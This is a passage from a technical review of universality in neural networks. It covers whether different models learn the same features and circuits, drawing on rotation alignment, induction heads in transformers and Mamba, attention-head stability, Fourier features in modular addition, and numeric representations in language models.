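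The critics' results give more support to universality among models of the same kind. In six language models from different families, the distances between descriptions of similar objects ranked in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that language models arrange inputs alike, even in detail, but the claim that vision and language models are converging on that same arrangement is now weaker.

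### Can researchers translate between models?

If two activation spaces have the same shape, a simple mapping should connect them. Moschella and colleagues describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors, instead of by its coordinates. A rotation doesn't change these similarities, so the descriptions are comparable across models. According to Huh and colleagues, this method made it possible to combine an encoder trained on English with a decoder trained on French without training a stitching layer.

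Other methods can translate embeddings without knowing which inputs correspond. Koepke and colleagues cite Jha and colleagues (2025), who did this using cycle consistency. This method trains one translator from model A to model B and another from B to A, so that a round trip returns the original embedding. The translations must also resemble real embeddings from B, since otherwise any reversible code would satisfy the round trip.

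Such a translation is informative only if the spaces are irregularly shaped. If the months formed a perfect circle in both spaces, a translation could shift every month one place along and the reverse translation could shift it back, so the round trip would be perfect even though every month was mistranslated. Successful translation is therefore evidence that two models share detailed geometry. However, Koepke and colleagues warn that such results come from restricted settings and don't extend to realistic collections of images and text.

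These methods test whether activations correspond, but not whether the models use them in the same way. To test that, researchers can take a steering vector, a direction they add to one model's activations to change its behavior, and translate it into a second model's activation space. If the translated vector has the same effect there, the correspondence matters for the models' behavior.

### Are features the same up to a rotation?

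*Polymorphism Is Rotation* applies both kinds of test to nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models with different seeds. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than always guessing their average would. The paper then fits a single rotation between the two models' activations. With this rotation, the SAE's explained variance on the second model came within 0.025 of its value on the model it was trained on.

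The rotation looked random. Its distance from the identity matrix was within 0.1 percent of √(2 · 512) = 32, the value expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. This is plausible because the activations come from the residual stream, whose axes have no meaning of their own. If rotations count as relabelling, two models that differ only by a rotation have the same features, as strong universality requires.

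Sparsity helps connect a match between spaces to a match between features. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that dictionary-based methods assume the world has a sparse underlying description, while methods that align whole spaces assume only that the spaces correspond up to certain transformations. A rotation that aligns the two models' spaces also turns one model's sparse dictionary into an equally sparse dictionary for the other, whereas an arbitrary choice of axes would usually make far more features active at once.

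But two of the paper's results don't fit well with a random rotation. SAE features from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 with their closest match, even before the rotation. A random rotation should leave corresponding directions almost perpendicular, so even the closest matches should have a low cosine. The SAEs might have started from the same weights and changed little during training, but then the high similarity would come from the SAEs, not the models.

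The steering results are just as puzzling. The paper states that the rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but also that their effects were always inverted in the Pythia models. A random rotation would leave a vector nearly perpendicular to its original direction, so an unrotated vector should have little effect rather than the opposite effect. The reconstruction results are promising, but they come from small models and reveal little about rare features.

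### When do matching spaces imply matching neurons?

Rotating activations makes no difference only where a network doesn't treat the axes separately. Suppose network A's neurons receive z₁ and z₂, while network B's receive (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These inputs differ only by a rotation and a reflection. But after the ReLU, A's outputs bend where z₁ or z₂ is zero, while B's bend where z₁ = −z₂ or z₁ = z₂. No weighted sum of A's outputs bends along B's lines. If both networks use these neurons, no linear transformation can make their next layers match.

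Yamins and Nayebi turned this idea into a theorem about two networks with ReLU neurons or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The theorem assumes that, in two successive layers, linear maps with a constant term turn A's activations before the nonlinearity into B's. If this holds exactly for all the task's inputs, every neuron that the task uses in A's earlier layer has its own counterpart in B, though ReLU counterparts may differ in scale. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its input crosses zero and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight. For example, if the task uses at least 400 of the 512 neurons in A's earlier layer, at least 78 percent of that layer's neurons must have counterparts in B.

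Yamins and Nayebi call the linear match "weak alignment" and the match between neurons "strong alignment". These terms don't correspond to weak and strong universality. Two networks that add modulo 113 using different frequencies can share an algorithm, as weak universality requires, even though no linear map connects their activations. So the theorem doesn't show that weak universality implies strong universality.

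Under a second theorem, a linear match in a final layer alone implies that the neurons in all the earlier layers under comparison match too. The theorem assumes that these layers have no redundant neurons and that the weights avoid certain exceptional values. Random weights would avoid these values with probability 1, but training doesn't choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it favours the exceptions. They also prove versions for networks that match only approximately, but haven't calculated the constants that determine how close the match has to be.

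In transformers, the result about matching axes applies to the attention and MLP components but not to the residual stream. This agrees with the apparently random rotations between Pythia models. The result is harder to reconcile with GPT-2 Medium, where Gurnee and colleagues found close counterparts in other seeds for only about 1.3 percent of MLP neurons. If the theorem's conditions held there, most of the necessary neurons would have counterparts. So either the activation spaces don't match closely enough, or most of the neurons are unnecessary. Researchers could find out which by measuring the linear match between activations before each MLP nonlinearity, then deleting neurons to see how many are unnecessary.

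## Do the circuits that use the features recur as well?

Two networks can have the same features and still combine them differently, so evidence that features recur doesn't show that circuits do. Some circuits recur widely, especially the one that lets language models continue a repeated sequence. On other tasks, models give the same answers using clearly different components.

### How the same features can form different circuits

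Two networks can have the same features but compute XOR with different circuits. Suppose networks A and B each have one neuron that counts the inputs that are on, one that detects when both are on, and two that detect when only x₁ or only x₂ is on. Every feature in A has a perfect match in B, and both networks also use all four neurons for other tasks. To compute XOR, A subtracts twice the "both on" neuron from the count, while B adds the two "only" detectors. If we delete the "both on" neuron from both networks, A outputs 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are on, while B still computes XOR correctly.

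A and B perform the same function in the same layer, but they differ in their wiring, that is, in which components read which features. Circuits can also differ in which layer they occupy and when they form during training. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott gives the example of a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a model track noun phrases. The head numbers are arbitrary, like neuron numbers, but the layer is not, because each layer can only use what earlier layers have computed.

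### Induction heads: the best case

Suppose a language model reads "Ada Lovelace met Ada" and has to predict the next word. If we treat each word as one token, a transformer can find the answer with two attention heads:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The activations at "Lovelace" now also record that the preceding token was "Ada".
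2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Ada" looks for a position whose preceding token was "Ada". It finds "Lovelace" and raises the score of that word as the next token.

The same two steps work for any pair of tokens. The induction head must be in a later layer than the previous-token head because it uses information that the previous-token head has written.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, made the induction circuit well known. Trott draws on that study and later work to argue that the circuit is a promising candidate for one that generalises. Induction heads appear in transformers of various sizes, form at similar points in training and tend to sit at similar relative depths. They also share their wiring, but this is partly true by definition, since an induction circuit consists of an induction head and a previous-token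 head.

The timing is more surprising. Trott cites studies in which several specialised circuits began to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens of training. The previous-token heads in the Pythia models he studied fit this pattern, since they began to form at roughly 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and faster, and their strongest heads attended more to the previous token.

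These findings support strong universality for at least one core circuit, but induction heads are a more favourable case than most circuits, for two reasons. Trott points out that their function is closely tied to the training objective, since earlier sequences help to predict upcoming tokens. Researchers also define that function in terms of tokens, the units that the model processes, rather than a human concept that the model may divide up differently. Researchers still debate how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, but the evidence that the heads recur doesn't depend on the answer.

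### The same algorithm without attention

Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't contain this circuit in the same form. Each layer instead updates its running summary of the text, called the state, after every token. Before the update, a short convolution mixes the current token with the three before it.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to look for Mamba's version of the circuit. In the example, this means running the model on the original text and on a copy with another word in place of "Lovelace". They then insert activations from the second run into the first, let the change spread only along chosen connections, and measure how much the score for "Lovelace" falls.

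They first changed the state just before the second "Ada", one layer at a time. The score fell most at layer 17 of 24 and less at layer 20, while changing most other layers had little effect. They then found that the important information entered layer 17's state at "met", the token after "Lovelace". Changing what the convolution received there from either "Ada" or "Lovelace" affected the answer, so the convolution had combined the two.

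| Step | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Link "Lovelace" to the "Ada" before it | Previous-token head | Convolution in layer 17 |
| Store the link | Activations at "Lovelace" | State of layer 17, updated at "met" |
| Retrieve "Lovelace" at the second "Ada" | Induction head in a later layer | State of layer 17 |

The one-token delay is a real difference. Mamba could in theory store the pair as soon as it reads "Lovelace", and Wang and colleagues don't know why it does so one token later. They saw the same delay in an early look at another task, in which the model has to identify who received a drink from John.

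This result favours weak universality. Both models link each token to the one before it, store the link and look it up later, but they use different components and work at different positions in the text. However, Wang and colleagues judged the two circuits to be analogous without measuring how similar they are, and they studied only one Mamba model, with 130 million parameters.

### Do attention heads recur when only the seed changes?

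Most attention heads are harder to describe than induction heads, so Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads without first working out what they do. They trained 26 variants of GPT-like models, with 50 seeds for each two-, four- or eight-layer variant and five for each 12-layer variant. For every head, they recorded how much each token attends to the tokens before it. They found the head with the most similar pattern in the same layer of each of the other runs and averaged the similarities.

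In an eight-layer model, this score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again in the last layers. Deeper models had a larger dip in the middle. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers, the scores rose only slightly, so the missing heads had not simply moved to another layer.

A score of 0.70 may also mean less agreement than it seems to. The measure is the cosine similarity between two attention patterns, and different heads can score highly on it when the text is short. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones, while another attends only to the preceding token. The first token can attend only to itself, so the two heads agree there. On a text of n tokens, their similarity is:

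similarity = √((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/n)

This gives 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that scores fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute the drop to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of it could come from the measure itself.

In deeper layers, the unstable heads mattered more to the model than stable heads in the same layer. Unstable SAE features, by contrast, had mattered less to GPT-2's predictions than stable ones. The residual stream, which carries the heads' combined output, was much more stable than the heads. Networks with different seeds may thus pass on similar information while dividing the computation differently among their heads, which is evidence against strong universality for circuits in the middle layers. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the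 other updates, made the heads substantially more stable, so how much they differ depends on the training procedure.

### Comparing numbers

If heads differ between seeds, models from different developers might differ more. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a 2026 workshop study, tested this in models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, using the simple task of comparing numbers. Across sizes, Qwen models had a highly consistent circuit in which a small set of attention heads writes the information needed for the task. In models from other families, this information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

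*Beyond Patching* (2026) found a similar contrast between two much smaller models. GPT-2 Small compared numbers mainly in two attention heads. Pythia-160M used five heads and part of its MLP layers, and the MLP components also helped it make verbs agree with their subjects. Both models have 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the number of heads can't explain the difference.

The Qwen results support strong universality among models with very similar recipes. They don't show which part of the recipe matters, because models in a family usually share much of their design and training data. The differences between families are evidence against strong universality across all language models.

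These findings are less informative about weak universality, which allows circuits to vary as long as they follow shared principles. We can't infer a computation's algorithm from whether it takes place in two attention heads or in many components. One model could compare numbers digit by digit while another places them along a line, and either method could use a few components or many. The clock and pizza networks raised the same problem, which researchers could address only by working out what the neurons compute.

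### Shared concepts at different depths

Wilam compared two coding models, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that largely the same programming constructs have their own neurons in both. The signal was clearest about two thirds of the way through Qwen's 28 layers, but only about a fifth of the way through DeepSeek's 32.

The neurons also built up differently from layer to layer. For six Python keywords, including "import", "break" and "pass", Qwen already had a burst of consistently active neurons in layers 2 and 3. DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12, after which the number rose smoothly.

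This second result makes the first less certain. DeepSeek's signal was clearest in layers 6 and 7, where very few neurons were consistently active for these six keywords. Because the signal is a share of the active neurons, it is unreliable when there are so few of them. Where the signal appears also depends on what counts as a signal. A simple classifier identified constructs from Qwen's activations with at least 97.6 percent accuracy in every layer, so the information was available throughout the model.

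Wilam also compared equivalent constructs in Python and Rust, such as loops. DeepSeek reused almost twice as many neurons across the two languages as Qwen did. In both models, the overlap between languages was largest for iteration and smallest for function definitions.

To test whether the neurons matter, Wilam deleted the ones specific to each of seven Python constructs in Qwen. For four constructs, this clearly harmed predictions more where the construct appeared than where only its keyword appeared. Deleting random neurons did not have the same effect. The results for two other constructs were marginal, and the test failed for "break". He did not run this test on DeepSeek.

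Wilam calls these sets of neurons "circuits", but they contain no weights or connections. His results are therefore evidence about which concepts get their own neurons and in which layers, not about whether the two models compute anything with the same connections. The results fit weak universality well, because the task seems to influence which concepts the models represent without determining how the models arrange them.

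### Shared circuits in vision models

The best evidence for shared circuits in larger networks comes from image classifiers. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended joint dictionaries from single layers to whole circuits. They started from cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but have features that help reconstruct the outputs of several later layers. They trained a single transcoder on two vision models at a time, then looked for the features each model needs to recognise a class, such as rabbits.

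For each pair of models, the circuits for a class had a few hundred features in common. These shared features alone gave 89 to 98 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in both models. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to the other without training the second model further, which would be hard if the models recognised objects in unrelated ways.

But hundreds of other features existed in the dictionary for both models, and only one model's circuit used them. Thasarathan and colleagues take this to mean that the models weight the same concepts differently. These features are a counterpart in real models to the XOR example, in which both networks had a "both on" neuron but only one needed it to solve the task.

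The result supports strong universality for core circuits, because the shared features account for most of the extracted circuit's accuracy, but it doesn't show that all circuits are the same. Joint training also favours features that serve both models, so the shared part may be somewhat overestimated. The 89 to 98 percent is relative to the extracted circuit's accuracy, so if that circuit reached 80 percent, the shared features would reach only 71 to 78 percent.

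### How much do circuits vary within one model?

Researchers need to know how much circuits extracted from the same model differ before they attribute a difference between circuits to the models. Makou, Niu and colleagues measured this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models and a longer version of the induction task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. They drew the words from four groups, from rare to very common, and added a fifth condition that sampled words by their frequency. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, for a total of 75.

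An algorithm extracts a circuit by going through the connections between components and removing each one if doing so barely changes the output. Makou and colleagues then measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one.

| Pythia model | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
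| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The circuits differ slightly more between rare and common words than within either type, which could mean that the models process the two differently. This difference is smaller than the variation between extractions, which rarely agree even when the model, the task and the type of word stay the same. In the 1.4B model, the overlap is 0.385, which means that two circuits of equal size share only about 56 percent of their connections.

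This can happen when heads are redundant. If two heads deliver the same information and one is enough, the algorithm can remove whichever it tests first, but then has to keep the other. A small change in the inputs can change which head it keeps, even though the model works the same way.

Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences matter by adding the connections that appeared in only one condition to those common to all five. On average, the added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as in their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with the words for which the algorithm had found them. In the four larger models, the connections that most conditions shared recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow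 two separate rules, so the method can find specialisation when it exists.

The induction circuit, formed by previous-token and induction heads, was much more stable than the rest. Between 85 and 100 percent of it appeared in all five conditions. The connections found in only one condition mostly involved attention heads with diffuse patterns or heads that attend to the start of the text.

Some variation within a model is real, though. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma 2 2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits. He measured how important each connection was for each of the 64 combinations of lengths, then grouped combinations whose rankings of the connections had a correlation of at least 0.6. This gave about five groups, such as sums of equally long numbers and sums in which the first number is longer. Lowering the threshold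 to 0.4 gives one group, and raising it close to 1 gives nearly 64.

Sun's groups also correlated with the model's accuracy. Gemma added more accurately when the longer number came first, and swapping the two numbers could change its accuracy by more than 20 percent. This suggests that the model doesn't use one general method for addition. Unlike Makou and colleagues, Sun did not test whether the circuit for one group also works for another, so the link between circuits and accuracy is still a correlation.

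Both studies matter for comparing models. If researchers extracted one model's circuit from short numbers and another's from long ones, they could mistake a difference between inputs for a difference between models. Even with identical inputs, they should extract each circuit several times and check whether the two models differ more than repeated extractions from the same model do. The contrast between a few heads in Qwen and many components in other families looks larger than the variation Makou and colleagues found, but they studied copying, and circuits for comparing numbers may vary more.

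A high overlap can also mislead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for unrelated tasks in the same model, such as addition and answering science questions, share a large core. When each circuit contained the top-ranked 10 percent of components, this core made up 83 and 88 percent of all the components that appeared in any circuit in two Gemma models, and 45 to 49 percent in Llama and Qwen models. It consisted almost entirely of MLP layers, which most tasks seem to need. Two models could therefore appear to share a circuit for comparing numbers only because both use their MLP layers for nearly everything. To rule this out, researchers can check whether the two circuits resemble each other more than either resembles the other model's circuits for unrelated tasks.

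## How do task, data and architecture decide which features are learned?

Under weak universality, networks that share a task, training data, architecture and training procedure learn features from the same family. Changing any of these can change which features the family contains.

The task limits which features are useful, the data determine which of those occur often enough to be worth learning, and the architecture determines which are easy to compute. The random seed determines whatever is still open. If only one good set of features is left, networks will learn it from every seed, and strong universality holds for that combination of task, data and architecture. If many equally good sets are left, networks trained from different seeds will learn different features, even when the rest of their training is the same.

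### Why symmetric tasks lead to waves

Networks that add modulo n store numbers as waves, and the symmetry of the task helps explain why. If we add 1 to the first number and subtract 1 from the second, the sum stays the same. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a group of such transformations leaves a network's output unchanged, then under certain conditions the network's weights must form the group's Fourier transform, which for modular addition consists of waves.

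A single unit is enough to see the idea. Suppose it multiplies n inputs by complex weights w(0), w(1) and so on, adds up the products and outputs the absolute value of the total. Suppose also that the output stays the same when we shift all the inputs along by one place, whatever the inputs are. Shifting the weights can then change them only by a common factor λ with absolute value 1:

w(j + 1) = λ · w(j)

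After n shifts the weights return to their starting values, so λⁿ = 1. For example, when n = 7, λ must be a rotation by a whole number of sevenths of a turn. The weights therefore move around a circle in equal steps, which is a wave with a whole-number frequency.

This argument determines the kind of feature but not the frequency, since every frequency satisfies the equation. It also assumes that the network already respects the symmetry, a property that training still has to produce.

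### Which waves give the largest margin?

A second theory starts from training. With a very weak penalty on the weights, the best solution is the network with the largest margin relative to the total size of its weights. The margin is the right answer's lead over the closest wrong answer, on the input where that lead is smallest. Any network can increase its lead by scaling up its weights, so margins are only comparable between networks whose weights have the same total size.

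Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) work out this solution for modular addition in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They assume a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, trained on every possible pair of numbers. The inputs are one-hot, meaning each number is a list of zeros with a single 1 in that number's place. Under these assumptions, each neuron in the best solution uses a single frequency, and the network uses every frequency.

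Addition modulo 7 shows why using every frequency helps. Suppose the network has a fixed total strength to divide among its three frequencies. For each frequency, an answer's score is twice the cosine of the angle between that answer and the correct one.

| Frequencies used | Strength of each | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
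| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 2 | −0.33 | 2.33 |

With all three frequencies, the waves cancel evenly across the wrong answers. The calculation depends on the form of the penalty. In the one Morwani's group uses, both the penalty and a neuron's output grow with the cube of the neuron's weights, so the network can split the same output among several neurons without increasing the total penalty.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of k numbers modulo a prime p. The proof requires at least 2^(2k−1) · (p − 1)/2 neurons, though fewer may be enough, according to the paper. For sums modulo 113, the formula gives 448 neurons for two numbers and 7,168 for four. In an experiment with four numbers modulo 47 and 2,944 neurons, almost every neuron learned a single frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over all 23 frequencies.

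The seed then hardly affects which frequencies a network learns, as in the wide networks of He and colleagues. But Chughtai and colleagues' networks used only a few frequencies, and which ones varied with the seed. The task was the same, so another part of the setup must explain the difference.

### What the architecture makes cheap

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* traces the number of frequencies a network learns to the embedding. For addition modulo n, networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned all of the possible frequencies, about n/2. Networks with a trainable embedding before the hidden layer, or more hidden layers after it, used far fewer. In a larger set of networks with moduli up to about 5,000, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

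The paper's theorem about random frequencies gives a formula for how few are enough. With m frequencies of equal strength, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a δ of about 0.16 and a probability of one half, this simplifies to m > ln n. Modulo 113, five of the 56 frequencies are enough, which happens to be the number Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. A probability of 99 percent requires nine frequencies. Doubling n raises the required number by only 0.7, because each extra frequency rules out a share of the remaining wrong answers. These numbers are estimates, since the proof replaces the cosine with a parabola, which overstates the correct answer's lead over distant ones.

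The theorem explains how a network can work with few frequencies, but not why it doesn't learn more, which would give a larger margin. The cause is unknown, according to the paper. One plausible explanation is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Consider two linear maps from the inputs to the hidden layer, one with a single direction of strength 2 and the other with two directions of strength √2 each. If the network stores the map as one matrix, the penalty is 4 in both cases. If it stores the map as the product of an embedding and a second matrix, the lowest possible penalty is twice the sum of the strengths, so 4 for the single direction and 5.66 for the pair. With an embedding, the penalty is therefore lower when the map concentrates on fewer directions. Each frequency needs two directions of its own, so this would favour fewer frequencies. More layers should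 strengthen the effect. This explanation fits the frequency counts but still needs to be tested, for instance by training the same networks without weight decay.

Whatever the cause, strong universality can be nearly true or plainly false for the same task and data, depending on whether networks learn all 56 frequencies or only a few. There are about 3.8 million possible sets of five frequencies, and two networks that each learn five share 0.45 frequencies on average.

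The learning rule, which determines how training adjusts the weights, also affects which features a network learns. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks trained to add modulo 31 under different learning rules. Networks trained with a rule called full credit equalization relied on a small set of leading frequencies, as the reference networks did, but they spread their reliance over more of these frequencies.

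### What the data make worth storing

In modular addition every frequency is useful on every input, but most features of images and text are only occasionally useful, and a layer of limited width has to leave some of them out. The toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues shows how which features are left out depends on how often each feature is active and on its importance, the weight that the loss gives to errors in that feature.

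Take a layer with a single activation, h, and three features, A, B and C, which are independently either on (1) or off (0). The layer can store two features on opposite sides of zero, for example as h = A − B. Then ReLU(h) recovers A and ReLU(−h) recovers B, as long as they aren't both on. If they are, they cancel and the network misses both. For a feature it doesn't store, the network's best guess is the feature's average. Writing p for how often a feature is on and I for its importance, the expected squared errors are:

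storing A and B: p(A) · p(B) · (I(A) + I(B))

leaving out C: I(C) · p(C) · (1 − p(C))

The table gives the total error for three datasets. In the first, A is on in 10 percent of inputs, B in 5 percent and C in 1 percent, and all three are equally important. The second makes C ten times as important. The third is like the first, except that A is on in 60 percent of inputs.

| Features stored | First dataset | C more important | A more frequent |
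|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.057 | 0.147 | **0.057** |
| A and B | **0.020** | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| A and C | 0.050 | **0.059** | 0.060 |
| B and C | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.241 |

When the features are equally important, the network drops the rarest one. Making C more important puts it ahead of B, even though B is five times as frequent. When A is on most of the time, sharing the activation with it causes so many collisions that storing A alone works best. Training can settle on weights between these four designs, so the boundaries are less sharp than they appear in the table.

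If B and C were equally frequent and equally important, storing A with either would give the same error, and the random seed would determine which one was used. So we should expect networks to agree on features that are clearly worth storing and to differ on those near the cutoff. A wider layer moves the cutoff further down the ranking of features. A different dataset reorders the ranking, and so does a different task, because a feature's importance depends on what the network has to predict.

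### Numbers in language models

Researchers can also study these factors outside toy tasks, in language models. In many of them, the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for these waves in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in models without ordinary attention such as Mamba, and in the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. A Fourier transform, which measures the strength of each wave, showed peaks at the same periods in all of them.

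A simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, used in place of the model, produced the same peaks. People presumably write round numbers more often than others, so the counts rise and fall with a period of ten. A peak may therefore reflect only word frequency, which would make it weaker evidence for universality than it appears.

Fu's group accordingly added a stricter test. They trained a linear classifier to read a number's remainder from its embedding, for example its last digit, which is the remainder modulo 10. They prove that a peak at the right period is necessary for this to work but not sufficient. Suppose an embedding has one dimension and places the number n at

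e(n) = r + B · m

where r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and m is n/2 rounded down. For the numbers 0 to 9 and B = 0.1, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.4 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.4, so one cut separates them. For B = 2, the formula gives e(n) = n. Even and odd numbers now alternate along the line, and no single cut gets more than six of the ten right. But the averages of the two groups are still exactly 1 apart, so the wave with period 2 is as strong as before.

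### Which ingredient makes the difference?

To find out what produces readable remainders, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, changing one factor at a time. They scored the classifier on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the last digit, 87 percent accuracy gives a score of 85.4.

They first varied the architecture and the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates.

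| Architecture | Last-digit score with AdamW | Last-digit score with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |
| LSTM | about 0 | not reported |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 keep a running summary of the text, as does the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM had a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer, yet nothing about the last digit could be read from its embeddings. The cause was its lack of residual connections, which let activations skip past a layer. Adding them fixed the problem, while reducing the depth from 12 layers to four made no difference. Neither optimiser was better for all three architectures, since Muon helped two and slightly hurt the third.

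They then kept the transformer and Muon and altered the text.

| Change to the training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged with those of other sequences | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

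The peaks remained after all of these changes, but the digits did not stay readable. The score fell gradually as the text lost more information about which numbers appear with which words and with each other, and no single signal accounts for the whole effect.

In models trained only on addition, the features learned also depend on how the tokeniser splits numbers into tokens. Llama 3's tokeniser cuts long numbers into groups of up to three digits. To add numbers of up to nine digits, the model has to produce each group as a sum modulo 1,000, plus a possible carry. For example, 700 + 800 puts 500 in the last group and carries 1. Under both optimisers, models trained this way learned nearly perfect features for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When all the numbers and sums were below 1,000, each fitted into one token and no sum had to be reduced modulo 1,000. The features then depended on the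 optimiser and the seed, and with AdamW the model trained from one of the two seeds never learned to add unseen pairs.

The base in which the numbers are written also affects which features are learned. Models trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the classifiers stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 each split into two factors with no common divisor, while 16 doesn't, so the Chinese Remainder Theorem provides a shortcut only in bases 10 and 15.

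This is unusually good evidence about causes, though most of it comes from models of one size, and the addition experiments used only two seeds per optimiser. A classifier can show that information is available, but not that the model uses it. When the researchers then trained their models on addition with six and nine digits, the model that had seen the original text learned markedly faster than the one that had seen random numbers, which suggests that this information matters.

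### Changing the mix of languages

A change in the data doesn't always change how a model organises its features. Barez and colleagues name architecture, data and the course of optimisation as sources of divergence between models. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20 to 90 percent. They found less divergence than one might expect.

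For each feature, they calculated how evenly its activity is spread over the five languages:

H = −(sum over the languages of q · ln q) / ln 5

Here q is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in a given language. The score is 0 for a feature active in only one language, 0.43 for one equally active in two, and 1 for one equally active in all five. In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. A model trained without any English showed the same pattern, so the shared middle layers don't depend on a dominant language.

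But models with only four layers didn't show the rise and fall, which suggests that the pattern needs a minimum depth. The tokeniser often split Arabic words into small fragments, so the first layers had to use their capacity to put them back together. In the model trained on 90 percent English text, a group of English features in the late layers was sometimes missing.

These results concern which layers do what. Harrasse and colleagues didn't match individual features between the models, so two models with the same curve could still have different multilingual features. The finding supports a shared principle, which weak universality requires, but doesn't settle whether strong universality holds.

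### Why comparisons of finished models can't settle the cause

Most comparisons between models can't show which factor caused a difference. Wilam acknowledges this about his two coding models, which differ in training text, architecture and initial weights. When he calls the depth of a concept "model-determined", he means only that it differed between the two models and stayed the same across Python and Rust. The table shows what some of the more controlled studies varied.

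| Study | Ingredient varied | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Seed | Architecture, data and task |
| Wang and colleagues | Architecture | Training data, tokeniser and task |
| Harrasse and colleagues | Mix of languages | Architecture and task |
| Fu and colleagues | Text, architecture and optimiser, in separate experiments | The other ingredients |

Even a controlled comparison shows a factor's effect only at the settings chosen for the other factors. Muon had opposite effects in Mamba-2 and the transformer, so a researcher who tested only one would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

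### Would scale and broad data remove the differences?

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that constraints on training shape a network's features, so networks under different constraints should stay different. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and act on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to humans, but they don't see red. A network's Umwelt, on this account, consists of its architecture, training data and objective. Two networks share features only where these constraints overlap. A network that tells dog breeds apart and one that finds tumours need different features, but this doesn't mean that either represents reality less accurately.

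The rival view is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that larger models trained on more varied data approach a single best model of the world. The two views disagree most clearly about the differences that remain between systems. On the Platonic view, these are noise or signs of incomplete learning and should shrink with scale. Bosch's group expects them to be systematic, because each system is well adapted to its own constraints.

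Scale removes some differences. A sufficiently wide network with one-hot inputs learns every frequency, and a wider layer in the toy model has room for B and C. Fu and colleagues could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 from language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. But extra capacity can only remove differences caused by a lack of capacity. It doesn't make remainders modulo 3 useful for sums in base 10. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 come from writing numbers in base 10, and other periods would help a model of any size trained on base-15 sums.

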